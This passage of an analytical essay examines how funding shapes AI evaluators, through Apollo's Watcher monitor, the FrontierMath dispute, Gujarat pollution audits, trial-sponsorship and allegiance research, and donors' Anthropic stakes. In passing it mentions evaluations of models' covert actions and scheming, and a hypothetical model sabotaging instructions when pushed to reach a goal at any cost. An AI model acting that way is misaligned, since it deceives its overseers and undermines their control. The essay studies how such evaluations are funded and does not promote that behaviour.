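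Apollo Research sells Watcher, a product that monitors AI agents as they write code (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). Watcher can block or redirect unwanted actions as they happen, and it lets a company analyze what its agents have done. A job advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, promotes it as one of the few security products that try to deal with deception and the subversion of oversight. Apollo looks for similar behaviors when it evaluates models. In October 2026, for example, it assessed the propensity of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon for covert actions.

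Apollo therefore stands to gain if customers worry about scheming, while fees from the companies it tests give it a reason to be reassuring. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator earns $2 million a year from evaluations and $20 million from monitoring software. An alarming report that raised software sales by 5% would bring in $1 million, as much as half a year of evaluation work. An evaluator whose product succeeds could easily end up in this position.

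Apollo's pilot at OpenAI overlaps with its product, Watcher. The pilot team will examine whether OpenAI could detect scheming, which Watcher is partly designed to do. A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak might help sell Watcher, even if the finding is correct. What the team learns about gaps in that monitoring could also help Apollo design the product. Apollo could prevent that use of the team's knowledge by keeping the people who assess OpenAI away from Watcher, but this would do little to reduce its financial interest in finding weak monitoring.

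If OpenAI became a Watcher customer, Watcher would instead be under pressure to judge it leniently. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from other services, as rules for financial auditors require.

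In a personal essay, *The case for AGI safety products*, Apollo's chief executive Marius Hobbhahn (2026) argues that such products are a good idea only if market incentives are close enough to the incentives for reducing extreme risks. Otherwise they are "an actively bad idea", because they pull an organization away from its purpose. He expects monitoring to meet this condition because many businesses want to stop AI agents from leaking their secrets, and solving that common problem should teach a company how to catch rarer and more dangerous behavior. He acknowledges that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

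This argument has considerable merit. People who build monitors learn how they fail, and income from thousands of ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on a few AI companies. But even a product that reduces a risk gives its seller a reason to overstate that risk.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over company money concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. After the investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, Epoch approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had them sign nondisclosure agreements and told them not to email the problems or put them into online editors, to prevent leaks. Many contributors believed that only Epoch would ever hold the answers.

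Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It needed OpenAI's permission to mention the company, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on December 20. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI promoted o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the FrontierMath paper but didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

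In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors argued in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that before agreeing to take part, contributors should have known about the funding and the chance that their work would help make AI more capable. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who was paying and what data OpenAI could see, and that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a non-negotiable condition. Fortune (2025) covered the dispute and quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

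Epoch later gave a fuller account in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that some AI company was sponsoring the work. It had told some of them and not others. The access worked as follows:

| | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All 300 | All except those to a holdout set of 50 |
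| Epoch AI | All 300 | All 300 |
| Anyone else | Only with OpenAI's written permission | Only with OpenAI's written permission |

Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the scores. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get that promise in writing. One contributor doubted this would help much, since it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Another commenter answered that breaking a written promise would at least carry more legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

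The holdout set was supposed to help check whether o3 had learned from the solutions OpenAI had. A much lower score on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked would suggest that it had. But Besiroglu cited this safeguard before it was ready. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and had not yet verified OpenAI's score, though he personally believed it.

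Fifty problems also give a fairly imprecise measurement. If a model's true success rate is 25% on both sets, its scores on the 250 problems and the 50 will often differ by several percentage points by chance. Even a 10-point gap would be weak evidence of cheating.

Some commenters were more worried about a use that the promise might not cover. OpenAI could run the benchmark on many experimental models and keep whichever training methods raised the score. The benchmark would then guide its research even if it never trained on the problems, and the final score might overstate the model's ability. Other companies could not do this because they depended on Epoch to run the test. The problem was that readers thought FrontierMath was a private test, when OpenAI, which held the record score, had most of the answers. None of this is evidence that o3's score was false.

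OpenAI did not need to be a major funder to impose these terms. One commenter used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that building the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. By then, Epoch had received about $13 million from its largest donor. A cap on the share of an evaluator's income from any one client would probably have allowed the contract, but requiring that evaluators be free to name their funders would have prohibited it.

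Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both to the public. It now lists its company contracts by year. The list gives no amounts and may omit contracts under $30,000. For 2026, it includes two contracts with OpenAI, one for an audit of FrontierMath's data and one for a verifier for a related set of open problems. Google DeepMind hired Epoch to evaluate its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. Epoch also consulted for the EU AI Office and for a unit of the investment firm Bridgewater.

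When choosing clients, Epoch considers whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, to avoid accidentally subsidizing its clients, and it uses any profit mainly to support its public research. This pricing addresses one objection to METR's policy, under which donors paid for an assessment of Anthropic, which is that such an arrangement subsidizes the company.

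### Evidence from pollution audits

Nobody has run an experiment on who should pay AI evaluators, but economists have run one on pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many factories there had needed a yearly pollution audit from a firm they chose and paid. Auditors had to be certified, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report. But the going price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the required samples.

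The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010. They made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits.
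- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also remeasured some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7% of those plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. The plants responded by polluting less, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

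Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms.

The trial does not prove that payment by the plants caused the false reports, because the researchers made the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another, since plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if a central pool paid but didn't assign auditors, and auditors could still take bribes if their pay rose without checks. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

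Gujarat adopted a version of the system in January 2015. The changes included random assignment of auditors, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which funds studies of development programs. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that software now assigns the auditors and the plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, so the plants still pay but can't choose their auditors.

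The most useful lesson for AI is that professional rules and the threat of punishment did little while plants hired their own auditors. Apollo's norms and the proposals to rotate evaluators resemble safeguards that Gujarat already had. AI evaluators could also borrow the rechecks by having a second team repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, provided the AI company gave it the same access.

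Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Chimney particles have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, but scheming has no such limit, and two competent teams may disagree about what a model's behavior means. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same job in the first year of the trial, whereas AI evaluators are few and specialized, so random assignment could send experts on biological weapons to look for deception. Plants that failed to submit an audit also risked closure, while most AI companies can decline an evaluation. We also can't infer the share of false reports in AI from the share in Gujarat, since AI evaluators often publish their methods and many of them chose the work because they worry about the risks.

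### Evidence from drug trials

Medicine offers far more data on industry funding, but none from an experiment that varied the funding itself. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

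Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the other studies had favorable results and half had favorable conclusions, about 64% of the sponsored studies would have favorable results and 67% would have favorable conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate quality and for the second as low.

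The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favorable findings. They may well be right, but companies could also be better at picking products that work, and a comparison of published studies can't easily separate the two explanations. Newer figures have a similar limitation. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92.1% of trials funded only by industry and 80.1% of those with mixed funding.

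Drug companies often run the studies they sponsor, which is closer to an AI company testing its own model than to Apollo testing it for a fee. The comparison with AI is therefore loose, but two of the Cochrane findings are still useful to readers of AI evaluations.

Sponsored medical studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups, and did better on blinding (hiding who received which treatment). If sponsors influenced the results, they probably did so in ways that these checks miss, such as comparing their treatment with a weak alternative. An AI company could similarly hire an evaluator to test for a danger that it already knows its model doesn't pose. Even if the evaluator did flawless work, the public would get a misleading impression of the model's safety.

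The review also found less agreement between results and conclusions in sponsored studies. Readers of a paid AI evaluation should therefore give the measurements, if the company has allowed the evaluator to publish them, more weight than the summary.

### Paying through a common fund

Under pooled funding, AI companies would still pay for evaluations but would not choose the evaluators. In Koivula and Tlaie's version, each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $60 billion would owe $30 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, provide the first money. The Forum lists sustainable funding for outside assessment among the problems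 that still need work.

The effect of a shared fund depends largely on who selects the evaluators. An evaluator that offends OpenAI today can still work for Google, but if one fund paid for everything, an evaluator that offended the fund's managers could lose all its income at once. A fund run by the companies might therefore be worse than separate contracts. Even without seats on the board, companies could influence the selection by helping to write the eligibility criteria or the list of approved test methods. Random assignment among qualified evaluators would limit this influence, but only in specialties that have several of them.

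Renewal would be a problem for the fund as well as for evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating evaluators after a set period, so that none grows too close to one company. An evaluator would then have less reason to please the company it was leaving, but it would still want its next assignment from the fund. To reward accuracy, the fund would have to measure it, probably with rechecks like those in Gujarat. The fund would also need income. If five companies each paid $30 million and one stopped paying because of a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would require a law.

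Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the company under review, including levies and payment by insurers, regulators or businesses that use AI. They think insurers deserve particular attention because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. This gives insurers a good reason to want accurate reports on ordinary accidents, but a weaker one for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed what the insurer would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues recommend no single model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works, but they urge progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026.

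A fund would not automatically give evaluators more freedom to publish. The company would still own the models and the confidential data, and it could refuse access or demand redactions no matter who paid. The fund could require every member to accept the same terms on access and publication, with an outside arbitrator for disputes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company withholds access without adequate justification. An evaluator could do that more comfortably if its next fee came from the fund, but the company could still leave if the system were voluntary.

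## Donors who believe advanced AI is dangerous

An evaluator that turns down money from AI companies, or wants to rely on it less, usually has to find donors. Many donors to AI safety work give because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their money helped start some evaluators and covers most of the costs of others, so it is reasonable to ask whether those evaluators would feel free to report that a danger was small.

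### What the donors have said about AI

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these donors. *Navigating Transformative AI*, the page for its AI fund, warns of catastrophic consequences if people handle the technology badly, and refers to many experts who think it could endanger human civilization. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen write that the most likely outcomes are positive. They concentrate on the worst cases, such as engineered pandemics or humanity losing control of AI agents, because companies have less commercial reason to prevent them. They are often skeptical of regulation aimed at smaller harms.

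Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind. According to Fortune (2020), that experience first made him worry that superhuman AI might destroy humanity. Manifold's *Jaan Tallinn*, a podcast interview page, links to his public list of priorities "for reducing AI extinction risk". He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has served on the board of the Center for AI Safety, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). Both organizations warn the public about AI.

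Tallinn finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants but shares the decisions with others. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains the method. Twelve recommenders estimated how much good each applicant would do with each additional dollar. For example, a recommender might have rated an evaluator's first $200,000 as very valuable and its next $500,000 as half as valuable per dollar. Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender, software combined the estimates, and he could then adjust the final amounts.

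The recommendations depended a good deal on who made them. The three recommenders on a track concerned with freedom recommended $265,000 for METR and $441,000 for Palisade Research. The three on a track concerned with fairness, who recommended much less money overall, recommended $15,000 for METR and nothing for Palisade. One of the freedom recommenders was Zvi Mowshowitz, who later commented on the embedded assessments of OpenAI by METR and others.

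Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds. Longview's *Grantmaking* describes the purpose of its AI grants as "Preventing an AI-related catastrophe". At least two staff members must regard a grant as exceptional before Longview recommends it, and the written recommendation includes the best case against it.

Some of METR's other donors have broader interests. The Pew Charitable Trusts, for example, is a large US charity best known for conservation and public policy work, and it has no comparable program to prevent an AI catastrophe. If METR found that the risks were shrinking, Pew could move its money to another subject with little embarrassment. That would be harder for a grantmaker that had spent ten years building the field of AI safety.

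A donor with broad interests may also pay for work motivated by worry about AI. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a project in which METR and the research organization RAND would develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's share was about $17 million. The Audacious Project funds work on many kinds of global problems, so the focus on dangerous AI probably came from the organizations asking for the money.

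### Who gave how much to whom

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, helped create Apollo Research. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant to the new organization, which planned, among other things, to detect whether models were deceptive. Open Philanthropy later gave Apollo general support. It also supported Palisade twice, according to *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

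FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies deception and security weaknesses in AI systems, raised much more. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's principal supporters.

| Recipient | Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 for startup costs | June 2023 |
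| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 | After June 2023 |
| Palisade Research | Open Philanthropy | $1,680,000 | June 2024 |
| Palisade Research | Open Philanthropy | $1,843,463 | May 2025 |
| Palisade Research | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $1,133,000 | 2025 |
| METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $548,000 | 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Up to $919,000 | 2025 |
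| FAR.AI | All donors | Over $30 million in commitments | 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 in nine grants | June 2022 to October 2026 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures are upper limits because they include matching pledges, which pay out only as other donors give. Palisade's $1,133,000 consisted of an early grant of $205,000 and a pledge of $928,000. If the Fund matched donations one to one, Palisade would have to raise $928,000 from other donors to collect the full pledge. The Fund introduced these pledges partly to make its recipients less dependent on any one donor.

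Epoch AI depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving, whose $47.8 million made up roughly 96% of all donations with a stated sum on Epoch AI's list as of November 2026. The share was already 93% before the very large grant of October 2026. Donations without a stated sum, such as a grant from Schmidt Sciences, would have to total more than $3.1 million to bring the share below 90%.

Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund account for another 2.5%, so about 98% of the listed money comes from donors who have publicly warned of an AI catastrophe. Epoch scores about 1.1 on a common measure of donor concentration, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each donor's share. An evaluator with four equal donors would score 4.

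Epoch is likely to remain dependent on Coefficient Giving. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a $68 million renewal over three years, during which Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. The October grant of $22.7 million is almost exactly a third of the total and may be the first year's payment. If Coefficient Giving declined to renew after the three years, Epoch would have to replace nearly $23 million a year, partly from its contracts, or shrink drastically.

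### Four ways a donor's belief could shape findings

A donor's belief can influence which evaluators exist and what they test, which can give the public a lopsided picture even if every result is correct. It can also influence how evaluators describe their results and which results they publish, and this can make a single finding misleading.

Coefficient Giving tries to influence which organizations exist. Its head of AI safety grantmaking considers it part of the team's work to help start organizations that the field lacks. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It encourages existing grantees to propose larger plans. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so the beliefs of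 a few people can determine which evaluators grow.

A donor doesn't change an evaluator's measurements just by helping to found it. Suppose Apollo runs a model 1,000 times and the model takes a covert action in 13 of those runs. If Open Philanthropy had never funded Apollo, perhaps nobody would have run the test, but the correct count would still be 13.

Donors also influence what evaluators test. Berger and Oehlsen list the evaluations they find valuable, including tests for scheming, sabotage, hacking and dangerous biological research. An evaluator that wanted to test how often chatbots give bad tax advice would probably have more trouble getting a grant from them. Evaluators can influence donors too, and may have persuaded them that scheming was worth testing for.

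The choice of which tests to fund can mislead the public even if every result is accurate. For example, there might be ten possible tests of a model, of which three would reveal a danger and seven would be reassuring. If donors pay for the three alarming tests and one of the others, 75% of the published results will be alarming, compared with 30% if someone had paid for all ten. This would badly mislead readers who want to know how dangerous the model is overall, but not those interested in only one of the dangers.

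Framing is how an evaluator describes its findings. For example, a model might sabotage its instructions only after a tester has told it to achieve a goal at any cost. If the evaluator leaves that condition out of the summary, readers will get a false impression of the model's ordinary behavior, even if the table of results is accurate. Readers can often correct for this by comparing the summary with the method, if the evaluator has published enough of the method.

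Selective publication is harder to spot. If an evaluator runs 20 tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a danger, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the evaluator published only the alarm, readers would see a result that looks quite solid but is probably worthless. Publishing all 20 results or announcing the tests in advance would reveal the problem.

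### The case against trusting these findings

A skeptic could argue that an evaluator's findings are unreliable if its donor believes AI is dangerous, because the donor wants evidence of danger, the evaluator knows this and needs the next grant, testing a model involves many judgment calls, and outsiders can't tell whether the evaluator made them in the donor's favor. Each of these premises is partly true.

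Worried donors have reasons to want accuracy, which the first premise leaves out. A false warning directs money to the wrong problem and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Berger and Oehlsen point out that they funded the groups behind two papers on biological risk with contrasting findings. One found that AI models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. They also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged their views.

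These examples come from the donor, which had a strong incentive to choose flattering ones. A donor mainly worried about future models could also accept RAND's result without changing its mind. But the result was unwelcome enough to be useful to critics of AI safety work, and it doesn't seem to have deterred other worried donors from funding RAND. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

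The second premise, that the evaluator needs the donor, is less true of an evaluator with several donors. METR says it relies on a wide range of independent donors, and FAR.AI says diverse funding helps it maintain its independence. If an evaluator has five equal donors and loses one, it still has 80% of its income. But if all five believe advanced AI is dangerous, a reassuring report that disappoints one may disappoint the others. In that case, a grant from Pew would protect the evaluator better than a grant from a sixth donor who shares that belief.

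Some of these donors also fund one another or share backers. Open Philanthropy gave Longview almost $16 million in October 2024 for general support. FAR.AI's supporters include the AI Safety Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn has contributed to both. AI companies also contribute to the AI Safety Fund, which paid Apollo to build monitors for scheming, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo refuses grants from the companies it evaluates, but some of their money can still reach it through the fund.

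Even a complete list of an evaluator's donors can leave out some of the money behind its work. METR's *About* page doesn't name Coefficient Giving as a donor, but METR lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff, and he is also the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, a laboratory. Greenblatt helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

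Editorial independence is the usual answer to worries about judgment calls. A donor with no right to edit a report can't delete an inconvenient paragraph, but the evaluator can still guess what the donor would like to read. Epoch AI looks for editorial independence in its partners. It also doesn't lobby and takes no position on whether AI progress is good.

The way donors review their grants could strengthen this tendency. At regular check-ins with grantees, Longview Philanthropy's staff examine whether the grant has made the world better and whether they would make it again. These questions are sensible for a charity, but an evaluator can more easily show that it made a difference by finding a danger that a government then acts on than by finding that a model is harmless. The donor could therefore reward alarming results even if it doesn't prefer them.

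Open data is the best answer to the claim that outsiders can't detect a slant. If an evaluator publishes its tasks, code and records of what the model did, a critic can repeat the test and interpret the model's behavior differently. Epoch's estimates of how much computing power companies use are fairly easy to challenge this way when they rest on public sources. Open data is less useful for tests of unreleased models, and it can't reveal a test that the evaluator ran but never mentioned.

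These evaluators have also published results that a worried donor might not have wanted. METR's trial with programmers, for instance, suggested that AI tools were less useful than the programmers had thought. But nobody outside these organizations knows how many similar results they have not published.

These replies show that findings are not unreliable simply because of who paid for them. A donor's fear of AI should barely reduce the credibility of a benchmark score that anyone can reproduce. Skepticism is more justified when an evaluator depends on one donor, keeps its data private and draws a conclusion that experts could reasonably dispute.

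A donor can also fund people who already share its belief, whereas the replies are based on the assumption that the belief affects evaluations through the evaluator's need for money. Evaluators who already agree with the donor would interpret ambiguous evidence the same way even if they didn't need the money, so neither editorial independence nor more donors would help.

### Evidence from psychotherapy trials

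Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying what happens when the people running a trial believe in one of the treatments. They call this belief allegiance, and a researcher can have it without any financial interest in the result. For example, a psychologist who has developed a therapy for depression may design the trial that compares it with a rival, train the therapists and write up the results.

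*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined 30 meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many trials, and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the researchers' allegiance and the results. This is a moderate correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and squaring it shows that allegiance statistically accounts for about 7% of the variation in results. The size of the correlation also depended on whether the meta-analysts favored the idea that allegiance biases research, so research on allegiance may have the same bias.

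*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covers 240 trials. In some of them, an author had shown allegiance to the therapy, for example by developing it or training the therapists. The therapy's benefit, measured as an odds ratio for a good outcome, was 1.31 times as large in those trials as in the others (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). If a therapy raised the recovery rate from 50% to 67% in trials without allegiance, it would appear to raise it to about 72% in trials with allegiance.

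Results varied a lot around the average. In 12 of the 30 groups of trials that Dragioti and colleagues compared, the therapy did better in the trials without allegiance. For cognitive behavioral therapy, the most common type, the ratio was only 1.07 and could easily have been due to chance. It rose to 2.39 where the researcher had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists.

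A correlation between belief and results could also arise because researchers come to believe in the therapies that work. *Investigator allegiance and the evaluation of psychotherapy outcome research* therefore stresses the difference between a possible confounder and a proven cause. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tried to separate the two explanations using 29 comparisons between versions of a trauma therapy that they considered equally effective. Researchers' allegiance still explained 12% of the variation in outcomes, though it should have explained none if researchers simply preferred the better treatment. This is decent evidence of bias, but it rests on a small number of comparisons and on the therapies really being equal.

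Good methods seem to reduce the problem. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes another analysis by Munder and colleagues, which covered 79 comparisons. Allegiance was more strongly associated with results in weaker studies, possibly because enthusiastic researchers put less effort into the rival treatment. Dragioti and colleagues found an allegiance effect in trials that didn't check whether therapists had delivered the treatment as intended (a ratio of 1.54), but not in trials that did (0.99). However, the estimate for the checked trials was imprecise, and allegiance was not related to the overall quality of the studies.

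The comparison with AI evaluation is rough. These studies concern researchers' allegiance, so they are relevant to donors only if donors choose evaluators who share their beliefs. A therapist's enthusiasm may also help patients directly, whereas a tester's unspoken expectations won't make a model scheme more. The tester can still write more provocative instructions, try more of them, or count an ambiguous action as sabotage. Psychotherapy also has many trials by people with different loyalties, while worried and skeptical teams have rarely run the same AI evaluation. Nobody can yet calculate an allegiance effect for AI evaluators, and the figure of 1.31 isn't a suitable estimate.

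The remedies are easier to apply to AI evaluation. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* recommends treating allegiance as a normal human tendency rather than an attempt to cheat, and cites research suggesting that being aware of it may reduce its effect. It also describes trials in which supporters of each therapy plan and supervise their own side. Similarly, an evaluator that fears scheming and a researcher who doubts it could agree on the instructions and scoring before testing a model. If they still disagreed, readers would at least know that the test was not the reason.

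### The complaint that donors neglect lobbying

Some advocates of AI safety laws complain that these donors favor research too heavily. The Center for AI Policy, a US group that wanted strict legislation against catastrophic AI risks, held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. A former employee argued that donors set an unreasonably high bar for advocacy and that major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts.

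The former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. This was a rough guess from incomplete public records, with a plausible range of 1% to 15%. The imbalance is partly due to US tax law, since donations to groups that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible and many foundations can't make them. The former employee accepted that the Center's mistakes, such as hiring too quickly, may also have lost it support.

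The complaint applies to some donors more than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center, and in its 2025 round it recommended about $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, $772,000 for the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety and $516,000 for the campaign group Encode. Longview Philanthropy says it supported US policy advocacy in 2025 as well as groups that evaluate AI capabilities. Coefficient Giving has since hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

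The donors could have spent far more on lobbying and publicity, and their preference for research is some evidence that they care about what it finds and don't mainly want to spread alarm. But because most of the money goes to research, people who want to change policy have a reason to become researchers. An evaluator founded for this reason might do careful work and still choose its tests with legislators in mind. Several of the donors also have a financial interest in the AI companies that lobbyists would put under pressure, and some readers of the former employee's complaint suspected that this was another motive for the donors' caution.

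## Donors and staff with ties to AI companies

Some donors who warn about advanced AI also own part of a company that builds it. An evaluator can refuse all money from Anthropic and still depend on grants from someone who gains when Anthropic's shares rise in value. This tie is indirect because the company itself gives the evaluator nothing. An evaluator also has an indirect tie to a company if its staff have worked with the company's people or are close to them.

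An AI company that pays an evaluator can threaten to stop paying. It usually can't use indirect ties this way, because it doesn't control what its shareholders do with their money or which former employees stay in touch. Any pressure from these ties comes from the donor's interests or the employee's loyalties. Most indirect ties are therefore weaker than a fee, but an evaluator that refuses company money can still have them.

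### What the donors own

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are Coefficient Giving's main funders, and Moskovitz is also on its board, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. Their fortune came from Facebook and the software company Asana, but they also invested in Anthropic. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle, which will reinvest the returns. Those shares should no longer make the couple richer, but they can give the couple's charities more to spend.

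The stake is probably worth far more now. In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), wrote that it was worth more than $7.7 billion, belonged to the Good Ventures Foundation, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio.

The first of these claims is plausible. For $500 million to become $7.7 billion, the shares must have risen 15.4-fold. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $61.5 billion in March 2025 and, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, at $965 billion shortly before June 2026, a 15.7-fold rise. Each old share rose somewhat less because Anthropic issued new ones in between. So $7.7 billion is about what these valuations imply, perhaps a little high, if the $500 million was a value from early 2025 and nobody has sold any shares since.

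Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported for the Associated Press. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, puts its value at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion by the end of the month. If Bass's figure was right for $965 billion, the stake has moved roughly like this, ignoring any new shares:

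| Time | Value of Anthropic | Implied value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before June 2026 | $965 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $12 billion |
| End of the first trading day | $1.76 trillion | $14 billion |
| Late November 2026 | Near $1 trillion | About $8 billion |

Bass's claim about the portfolio is more doubtful. Coacci reports that the couple put another $10 billion into their foundation. If the foundation still had $10 billion in other assets, a $7.7 billion stake would be 44% of the total. The stake would have been worth more than the other assets only briefly, around the public offering.

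Anthropic's own filings are unlikely to show whether the $7.7 billion figure is right. Allocations, an investment platform, notes that a company's registration statement lists the holdings of its officers, its directors and anyone with at least 5% of the shares. A $7.7 billion stake in a company worth $965 billion is 0.8%, well below that threshold. But US private foundations must publish annual tax returns that list their investments, so Good Ventures' return for 2026 could confirm or refute the figure if the foundation holds the shares itself.

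Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021 while seeking investors for the new company. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), the investment made Tallinn a billionaire. At Anthropic's value in late November, a stake of about 0.1% would have been enough to do so.

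Tallinn's public statements don't look like an attempt to protect that stake. In a BBC interview in December 2026, he called for a moratorium on training more advanced models. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) quotes him as saying "that process needs to stop". According to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026), he also approved of the Trump administration's decision to block the release of an advanced Anthropic model.

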